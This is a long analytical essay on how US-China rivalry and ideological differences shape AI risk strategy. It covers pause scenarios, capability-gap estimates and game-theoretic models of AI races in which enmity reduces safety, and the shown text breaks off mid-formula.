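# Geopolitical Rivalry and Ideological and Religious Differences in AI Risk Strategy

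## Why an AI risk analysis has to include rivals and their aims

AI risk strategy is the study of what governments and companies can do to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Most of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond that. The problem is partly technical, since it involves working out how to test such a system and how to stop it if it misbehaves. It is also political, because several states and a few dozen companies are building advanced AI at the same time, many of them distrust each other, and some disagree about what a good society is. The United States and China lead, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes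 the race between them as likely to intensify.

A single policy shows why an AI risk analysis has to include politics. Suppose the country that leads in AI orders its companies to stop training more capable models for six months so that safety research can catch up.

If the rival pauses too, both sides gain six months of research and the leader stays ahead. Neither has a new reason to hurry when the pause ends. The risk falls by an amount that depends on how the researchers use the time.

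If the rival keeps working during the six-month pause, the lead shrinks. A rival that starts seven months behind and matches the leader's old pace will be one month behind at the end. The leader still has the research done during the pause, but its companies restart with hardly any margin, and a few weeks of skipped tests may decide who is first. A rival that starts only four months behind takes the lead during the pause. After that, the safety of the world's most advanced system depends on a developer the pausing country does not govern.

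The rival might instead attack the leader, or steal its model files and build on them with none of the new safety work. It might also doubt that the pause is real. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues argued that the closer one actor comes to AGI, the stronger the incentive for others to stop it, "potentially at all costs", and that suspicion alone may be enough. They added that promising the system is safe and will benefit everyone does not help much, because the promise is hard to prove and the two sides may not share the values behind it. If the rival attacks or steals, the pause could leave the world worse off than no pause.

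The risk differs each time even though the order is the same, so the analysis has to include the rival's likely conduct as a framework condition, meaning a fact about the strategic setting that a policy must start from and cannot change at will or soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has accepted that his own proposal to slow down is subject to such a condition. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that any slowdown in democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes".

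### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck, 2025) describes it as a model that equals or beats human experts across a broad range of tasks, a somewhat higher bar than matching people in general. The difference matters less here than the two outcomes people fear from AGI.

One risk is loss of control, in which no human can correct or stop an AI system that acts against human interests. This would harm the country that built the system along with everyone else. The other is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others. Nobody knows whether AGI would provide such a lead, but a government that thinks it might will act on that belief.

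In an AI race, each developer speeds up because it fears another will finish first. The security dilemma, a related idea from international relations, arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. For instance, one government restricts chip exports to protect its lead. A rival government sees this as an attempt to hold it back and builds its own chip industry, which the first government then treats as a new threat.

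The remaining two terms, prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium, come from game theory. Suppose two states each choose to pause or to race, with invented payoffs. If both pause, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives each state a higher payoff whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, 1 instead of 0 if it races), so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing on both sides is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

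Now suppose both governments conclude that racing while the other pauses carries a serious chance of loss of control, and so value it at 2 instead of 4. Mutual pausing becomes a Nash equilibrium, since a state that breaks away drops from 3 to 2, and mutual racing remains one. The technology is the same in both games, but the governments rate the outcomes differently. An analyst who leaves out those ratings cannot tell which game the governments are playing.

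### Interests, values and beliefs

An actor's interests, values and beliefs all affect how it rates outcomes, and it helps to distinguish them. Its interests are what it needs for its security and wealth, its values are what it holds to be right or sacred, and its beliefs are what it thinks is true, including about its rivals.

Two states can share an interest and differ in values, and sometimes a single document shows both. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. He warned that AI makes it easier to find weak points in computer systems and "weaponise" them, and he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). Western governments have the same worry about Chinese models. Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute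 (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already examined the hacking skills of one in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). China, the UK and the US share an interest in keeping criminals from getting AI that can hack cheaply and without rest.

Chen also wrote that "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" could use AI against China's political and ideological security, for example by spreading "political rumours" with fake audio and video. To him this is a security matter like the other. To many Americans a good deal of what a Chinese minister calls political rumour is ordinary free speech, and an AI system that suppresses it is itself the danger. An agreement on hacking tools would ask neither side to give up anything it holds dear, whereas an agreement on "harmful content" would founder on the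 meaning of the words. (A minister's article shows what Beijing wishes to be seen worrying about. That may or may not be what worries it most.)

The 2018 workshop led to a similar conclusion. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on the long-term effects of technology, brought together AI safety groups, academics and staff of AI companies to discuss coordination among great powers. Duettmann and colleagues reported that any effort to keep AI "good" first needs a shared idea of what good AI is. A Western participant might define it as AI that complies with human rights, but a Chinese definition would probably differ. They therefore suggested looking for accounts of the social good that do not rest on individual rights if China is to take part. They acknowledged that they wrote from generally Western backgrounds. Their suggestion is less neutral than it looks, though, because someone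 who sees individual rights as the main issue will hear it as a request to concede that issue before talks begin.

Beliefs, unlike interests and values, can be wrong. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks this is because Americans assessing China's strength often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole landscape. People can at least try to measure the size of the lead.

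### How close the leaders are

The United States is ahead in AI. Published estimates of its lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months or more, so a six-month pause could erase it.

At the low end of estimates, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3% in October. Tests by CAISI, a US government body, found a larger gap. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the Beijing company's June model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six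 months.

Some of this disagreement arises only because the gap can be measured in test scores or in time, and a few percent on a test score can take a long time to gain. On the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 at its release in December 2025, 5% below GPT-5.2's 152.0. But OpenAI's o3 had passed 144.6 in April 2025, more than seven months earlier. By Epoch's estimate, the Chinese lag also averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to fourteen.

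The measured gap also depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, from June 2026, describes an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. He found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese companies, perhaps without meaning to, train for the public tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate science questions, it scored 91.4% against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, it scored 41.7% against 80.1%. The gap on GPQA Diamond is smaller partly because models that all score above 90% have little room left to differ.

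All these comparisons use models that outside testers can access. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so the models inside the American companies are very likely further ahead than the public record suggests. American models also lead in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 matches the closed, American-led frontier of six to seven months earlier.

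By late November 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad, which a US rule of 19 November restricts. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible lag at up to nine months and reported that the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index, while the best Chinese model scored 47. A week later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the same Chinese model only 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.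 The two reports conflict, and the index had recently changed its method, so neither figure is strong evidence.

During the six-month pause, a rival four months behind would overtake the leader two months before the end, while a rival nine months behind would still trail by three months when it ended. This assumes that the rival keeps its pace when the leader stops, which is doubtful. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that three US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of large-scale distillation, the training of a model on the answers of a more capable one. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design. If the accusation is largely right, a pause in American progress would also deprive Chinese companies of better models to learn from, and they would find it harder to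 pass the leader than to get close to it. Both the agencies and Moonshot have an interest in what they claim, and nobody has shown how much of the pace depends on distillation.

### The actors behind the flags

The figures compare two countries, but the people who train models in those countries want different things. In the second warning from the 2018 workshop, Duettmann and colleagues objected to an American habit of depicting China as one closed entity with a single AI drive, when many agencies, companies and agendas were involved.

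Later evidence supports this warning. After testing a Moonshot model in November 2025, CAISI noted a growing number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies also differ in how they get computing power. Moonshot rents much of it abroad and is directly hurt by American rules, while DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. An offer of access to computing power in return for restraint would tempt Moonshot more than DeepSeek.

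The United States is also divided. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents with their systems, and that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to follow. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers, and one San Francisco start-up cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to a model from Shanghai. A ban on Chinese models, which Washington might consider as a security measure, would affect these companies first.

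Other actors can affect the course of the race, even though they cannot win it at present. The European Union sets the rules for a very large market, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres, and reasons to deal with both Washington and Beijing. India has enormous numbers of users and engineers and has long avoided joining other countries' blocs. Russia trails in frontier models, but its nuclear arsenal and capable intelligence services are enough to sabotage a project or frighten those who run one. Smaller powers matter because of what they host. Taiwan makes most of the world's leading chips, and data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing power to Chinese companies. As that route closes, Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe.

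Non-state groups don't need a data centre of that size. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders watching it, so this is weaker evidence about real companies than it sounds. Still, The Decoder quotes UK AISI as calling the misuse of such models a "persistent and irreversible" risk, and a pause agreed between two governments would not recall the copies already published.

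### Does treating rivalry as given make it permanent?

The main objection to including rivals is that analysts who assume a hostile rival will recommend measures against one, and that talk of a race can help cause one. Qian expects something similar in Washington. If no lead over China ever feels large enough, "get ahead first" can always be used to argue against limiting the speed of AI development. Duettmann and colleagues thought that presenting AI as a cooperative project might make coordination more likely, but doubted that this would outweigh the incentives to compete.

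The objection is right about analyses that treat hostility as a constant and never re-examine it. But a framework condition only has to hold for as long as the policy runs. No American decision will change what the Chinese Communist Party wants within six months, so a six-month pause has to work with the party as it is, but a twenty-year programme can reasonably aim to change the relationship. Some conditions that look fixed also change quickly. The November chip rule altered Chinese companies' expected release dates within days. For each condition, an analyst can record how fast it could change and what would show that it had. A politician could still quote the analysis as proof that the rival will never change.

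American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and an American planner in 1955 would have been foolish to count on China's friendship. In 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing to meet Mao Zedong, who had led China during the war and still held the same ideology, because by then both governments feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other.

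## How hostility changes the choice between caution, racing and pausing

A government has more to lose from a pause the worse it thinks a rival's success would be. If Washington saw a Chinese superintelligence as merely disappointing, the chance of losing the race during a six-month pause would be a small risk to take for better safety research. If it expected the end of American freedom, the same pause would look reckless. Several researchers have used game theory to calculate how much a given level of hostility reduces caution, and they have also found cases in which bitter rivals would still choose to pause.

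### How much safety a developer gives up to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI, and most later models start from it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

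The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is large, a highly skilled team can take every precaution and still win. If μ is close to 0, all the teams are about equally skilled, so the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

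In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All the teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

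The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. If the team wins in place of a rival, the AI still succeeds with probability s, but the team gets 1 from that success instead of 1 − e. Winning is therefore worth se more than losing, and the benefit of the cut is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases. In those cases the cut raises its AI's chance of failure by ε, so the team loses ε/n overall.

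Teams keep cutting while the benefit exceeds the cost. The benefit shrinks as s falls, because winning with an unsafe system is worth less, and the cutting stops when se/μ equals 1/n. That gives

s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is below en. If μ is en or more, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams and μ = 1, safety is 1/(2e). The risk of disaster is 50% at full enmity (e = 1), 33% at e = 0.75 and zero at e = 0.5. Two teams that each rate the other's success as half as bad as a disaster are therefore as careful as two that don't care who wins.

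The risk rises with the number of teams. With five teams and μ still 1, the formula puts it at 80% at full enmity, and enmity has to fall to 0.2 before the risk disappears. For a given number of teams, only the ratio of μ to e matters, so a change in technology that makes skill count for more reduces the risk just as lower enmity does. If skill counted for twice as much (μ = 2), two teams at full enmity would take every precaution. Nobody has measured μ or e for a real developer, so these percentages are not forecasts and are useful for little beyond comparing one situation with another.

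### Why knowing more can raise the risk

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. For two teams at full enmity, this is x/2. A weak team therefore takes hardly any precautions, and even the strongest possible team (x = 1) chooses a level of only one half, the same level every team chose when teams did not know their own capability.

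A team that doesn't know its capability expects to win half the time, and each cut in safety hurts it in all those cases. If a team knows it is weak, it expects to win rarely, so it has little to lose by cutting safety and can improve its chance of winning. It therefore cuts deeply. A slightly stronger team then has to cut safety too to stay ahead, as does each team above it, up to the strongest.

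If every team knows every capability, the important number is the gap between the best team and the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken, and a larger lead lets it be more careful.

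The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with μ = 1, worked out from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams are ignorant of capabilities. Better relations also reduce risk less when teams have information. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk when teams are ignorant, but cuts it by only 11 percentage points when each team knows its own capability. In that case, the risk is still about 33% even as enmity approaches zero, because a team that took more precautions would lose to less capable teams that took fewer.

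Depending on μ, the risk can be higher when teams know only their own capability (private knowledge) or when they know everyone's (public knowledge). At an enmity of 0.5, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 56% to 19% when knowledge is private, and from 42% to 23% when it is public. Raising μ helps more in the private case because a careless team can then win only if all the teams happen to be weak. In the public case, a careless team can also win when two strong teams are close in capability.

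It would be odd to take this result literally and oppose the publication of tests like CAISI's, which measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. Governments that know nothing about each other's projects cannot check a promise to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Later work on information in technology races also qualifies the result.

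### When a rival's victory is worse than disaster

An enmity of 1 is already extreme, yet it appears in ordinary strategic reasoning. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival considers those two outcomes equally bad. It therefore builds, because its chance of ruin is 10% if it does and 20% if it doesn't.

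This result depends on the equal rating. If a Chinese system also carried a 10% risk of loss of control, and survival were still all that counted, the United States would do better to hold back at any enmity level below about 0.44.

Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, put enmity below 1 even for Nazi Germany. Katzke and Futerman quote him on the possibility that the first test would destroy the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expresses an enmity above 1, in which disaster is preferable to the rival's triumph. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but set it aside. Some people with power may hold such a view, whether or not it could be justified.

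The no-information formula still applies at e = 2, where a team considers a rival's success as far below disaster as its own success is above it. With two teams and μ = 1, safety falls to 1/4 and the risk of disaster rises to 75%. This is a new calculation, not one by Armstrong and colleagues. At these values, each team's expected payoff from the race is zero, the same as from a certain disaster, and neither team can improve on it by changing its own safety level.

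If each team knows its own capability, the risk at e = 2 is 78%. If everyone knows everything, the risk stays at 67%, because the runner-up has already dropped all its precautions at e = 1. Full public knowledge is therefore safer than ignorance when enmity is above 1.5, which reverses the ordering in the table.

These figures probably understate the danger, because a losing team in the model can do nothing to the winner. A real state that preferred disaster to defeat would have a reason to wreck the winning project, even if doing so harmed everyone.

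### Racing or pausing

Governments can rarely choose a precise level of safety, and are more likely to face a choice between letting their companies continue and making them stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models that choice for two states. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence. Its choice of inputs deserves more suspicion than its mathematics, which anyone can check.

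Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. Four other quantities describe the situation:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead, from 0 upwards.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse a rival's safe win is than one's own. It runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all).
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be far above 1.
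- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers doubt about whether anyone can build such a system and what it would take. When it is high, a lead or a burst of speed is less likely to settle the outcome.

A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W if the rival wins safely, and −C if the winner loses control. With two equally capable states and σ = 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause, but a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%. It has to weigh this gain of 32 percentage points against a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins.

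The result is one of four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race because neither fears catastrophe enough to give up the chance of winning. In Trust, each will pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. In Safe Harmony, both pause whatever the other does. The fourth, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses, and the laggard races to try to overtake it.

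When W = 1, the thresholds in the paper's appendix imply that the two equal states both race if C is below about 1.6, are in the Trust world if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause if C is above 8.9. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Hostility affects only W, but W also depends on how much the benefits of a win spill over to the loser and how quickly a win turns into military power. A friendly state that expects to become irrelevant could therefore have the same W as a state that detests its rival, even though different policies would help each of them.

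In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity in this model is W/(1 + C), where W is the drop from one's own safe win to a rival's and 1 + C is the drop from one's own safe win to catastrophe. For the equal states above, both race if enmity is over about 0.39 and both pause if it is under 0.10. In between, they need to trust each other to pause. Since W cannot exceed 1, neither can enmity, so the model again leaves out a rival who would prefer disaster to defeat.

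The translation also shows why dislike alone does not determine the choice. Because C is in the denominator, a government that dislikes its rival as much as ever can still move from racing to pausing if its fear of losing control grows. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing. They cite open letters, the 2023 Bletchley summit, the new government safety institutes, and polls, including one in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. Nearly all of this evidence is Western, and a mutual pause needs a high C in Beijing as well. Signing a declaration, as the Bletchley countries did, is also a much smaller commitment than stopping.

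The size of the lead matters as much as hostility. If W = 1 and σ = 0.1, as before, and both states put C at 2, they are in the Trust world when they are level. If the leader is ahead by 0.1, which gives it a 73% chance of winning an even contest, both race. If it is ahead by 0.2, which raises that chance to 88%, the leader pauses, because it still wins 62% of the time while pausing, and the laggard races. Fears and hostility are the same in all three cases, so a dispute over whether China is four months behind or nine could be a dispute about which case the two governments are in.

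The model's results are less firm than they look, for two reasons. First, the 15% risk comes from expert surveys whose answers are compatible with a wide range of figures. Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while the median forecast for extinction itself was often around 5%. Second, the same number also sets how much speed a racing state gains, so a more dangerous race is also a faster one. The thresholds for the equal states become 2.9 and 5.2 with a 5% risk, and 0.6 and about 21 with a 30% risk. At 30%, a mutual pause is easier to keep, but a state that expects its rival to race will hardly ever pause alone.

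The definition of "pause" here is also generous, because when both states pause, one still wins and there is no risk. This is more like slow, perfectly careful development than a moratorium. Under a real moratorium, nobody would win the prize, and the temptation to leave would depend on how long the moratorium lasted.

### Why the models disagree

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses an even simpler model. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops from 50% to x.

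Accelerating alone brings a country an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, the game has two equilibria, one in which both accelerate and one in which both hold back.

Hostility lowers B, the value of coming second, because a hostile country dreads its rival's success. Suppose A is 10, x is 20% and c is 2. If B is 6, accelerating alone gains a country 1.2, and the countries can hold back together. If hostility reduces B to 2, the gain rises to 2.4 and they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the technology is no more dangerous than before.

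Abraham and colleagues also model the choice as repeating until someone builds AGI. Until then, the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress, and a country that accelerates can expect its rival to accelerate permanently in response. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, that punishment lasts a long time and restraint can survive, provided that steady development yields more than a mutual race. As AGI gets closer, the benefits of ordinary progress count for less and the prize for building AGI counts for more, so restraint becomes harder to sustain at the stage where it matters most.

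Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic and concludes that the prospect of disaster does not deter the race, however terrible the disaster would be. In the model, two players are waiting to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gains a value V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D.

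Suppose, for illustration, that the prize V is 100, the cost I is 10, the chance of success π is 80% and the damage from ruin D is 500, and that the loser gets none of the prize. The player who deploys expects 80 from success, minus 100 from possible ruin and the cost of 10, for a total of −30. The player who waits while the other deploys expects −100. Each player expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by being second, so each tries to go first. The expected loss of 100 from ruin is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 12.5 to 137.5, and if D doubles it extends to 262.5.

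The same cancellation already occurs in the RAND model. Once one country has accelerated, both incur c whether or not the second accelerates, so the second does too, no matter how large c is. The two papers differ on what can happen if a country doesn't go first. Abraham and colleagues allow for both countries holding back, in which case neither incurs c, but in Tan's game, if one player waits, the other deploys. Tan defends this by saying that the RAND report describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his game describes a race already under way.

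The result depends entirely on that assumption. Suppose a player thinks that if it waits, the rival will deploy with probability q, and that otherwise nobody will deploy and both will get zero. In the example, waiting is now worth −100q and deploying is still worth −30, so the player deploys only if q is above 30%. If the size of the disaster, D, doubles, the cut-off rises to 65%. A larger disaster therefore does deter deployment, unless the player is sure that someone else will cause it anyway.

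Tan's basic game has no term for hostility. The closest thing is the share of the prize left for the loser. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize for competing players to wait as long as society would want, which is a lot to promise an enemy. Another result fits real rivalries better. If a player believes its own system is safer than the rival's, D matters to the decision again and favors going first. With D at 500, believing that one's own system is 80% safe and the rival's 78% is enough to justify deploying even a system of almost no value. Distrust of a rival's competence can therefore have the same effect as hostility. A frightening accident, which many people expect to slow the race, could also speed it up if each side concludes that the other is the careless one.

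Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is self-defeating if, as its advocates assume, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states understand this. A rival that sees such a weapon coming may attack before it is finished. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race would force them to build it in a hurry. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

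One analysis concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table fits the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

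The 11% depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3, as in the earlier example of two states deciding whether to pause, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would show restraint. If racing alone were then worth 2.9, each side would need to be more than 91% confident. If racing alone were worth more than 3, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

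The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree about how much a state gains by winning alone and whether holding back prevents anything. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security rather than dominance. A secure state gains little from winning a race it could have avoided, but a government that wants to spread its system or end its rival's gains a great deal. Ideology can thus turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, even if both governments agree completely about the technical risks.

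*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models a United States and China that can sabotage each other. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the equilibrium of the one-shot game each country sabotages the other. Adding AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Repeated play hurts here but can help in the model of Abraham and colleagues, so rivals who meet often won't necessarily learn to cooperate.

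Mutual sabotage is a plausible equilibrium only if sabotage works. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance isn't credible because neither country can carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

### Two equal players who know everything

Apart from the race among n teams, all these models have two players, and each player is a whole country treated as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit that this leaves out strategic interactions within a country. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a policy that takes ten years to show results. The warning about power inside the winning country points to a deeper problem. If victory would put a few officials or executives above everyone else, it would not have the same value for all Americans, and the people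 making the decision may be the ones who would gain from winning.

Both sides also have the same enmity in the models. In the two-team race with μ = 1 and no information, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 run no risk, and two with an enmity of 1 run a 50% risk. If one team is at 1 and the other at 0.5, solving for the equilibrium gives a risk of about 28%. The hostile team chooses a safety level of 0.68 and wins 60% of the time. The moderate team chooses 0.78, although it would take full precautions against an equally moderate rival. A government can therefore reduce the danger by moderating its own hostility, but that alone does not make the race safe if its rival stays hostile.

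The assumption that both countries agree about the risk is another simplification. In the RAND example with A at 10 and B at 2, accelerating alone gains 2.4. Suppose one country puts the harm from acceleration at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. If the more worried country expects this, it accelerates too, since it can no longer avoid the harm. If it wrongly assumes that its rival is just as worried, it holds back and comes second four times out of five. One government that doubts the risk is therefore enough to start a race, even without hostility.

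Finally, in each model, enmity is fixed before the race begins, but in practice the race itself changes it. Katzke and Futerman point out that when Americans call for using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", they give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. In the two-team case without information, an increase in enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 on both sides raises the risk from zero to 17%.

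Reducing enmity can lower the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. By their formula, the benefit depends on how hostile the rivals are to begin with. Reducing enmity from 2 to 1.8 lowers the risk from 75% to 72%, while reducing it from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 29% to zero.

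## What rivals believe about each other, and how to check it

Governments act on what they believe about a rival's strength and aims, and those beliefs are sometimes wrong. The United States began work on the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would get one first. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use the case to show how overestimating a rival can lead a country to neglect safety. They add that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat was in sight.

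An AI race could start in the same way. If Washington thinks Beijing is racing to AGI and speeds up in response, Beijing will see this and have a reason to race too, even if it had not planned to.

### Two explanations of the same build-up

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, described two ways of explaining such a contest in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and will keep pushing until someone resists. It sees concessions as weakness and demands more, so the right policy is firmness. In the spiral model, the rival is mainly afraid, and a security dilemma leads each side to conclude that the other is aggressive. Firmness then makes matters worse, and the right policy is reassurance.

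Governments in a spiral have trouble noticing it. Each knows that its own intentions are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too, so it can think of no innocent reason for the rival's alarm.

China's response to the American restrictions on chip exports fits both models. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China as a sign that Chinese companies are hard to hold back. Someone who favours the spiral model sees a frightened country making itself independent, while someone who favours deterrence sees an ambitious country that would have done the same anyway and has at least been delayed by the restrictions.

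Choosing the wrong model is harmful either way. If China is acting out of fear, restrictions could produce the race they were meant to win, while concessions would give China chips and time if it is acting out of ambition. Jervis thought neither model was right in general. The standard case for deterrence is the 1930s, and the standard case for the spiral is 1914. People who argue over the two policies usually disagree about what the rival wants.

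### When it helps to know a rival's strength

Beliefs about strength are easier to study formally than beliefs about aims. In the 2013 race model, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, but the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the set-up and payoffs, with two states, but add luck. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

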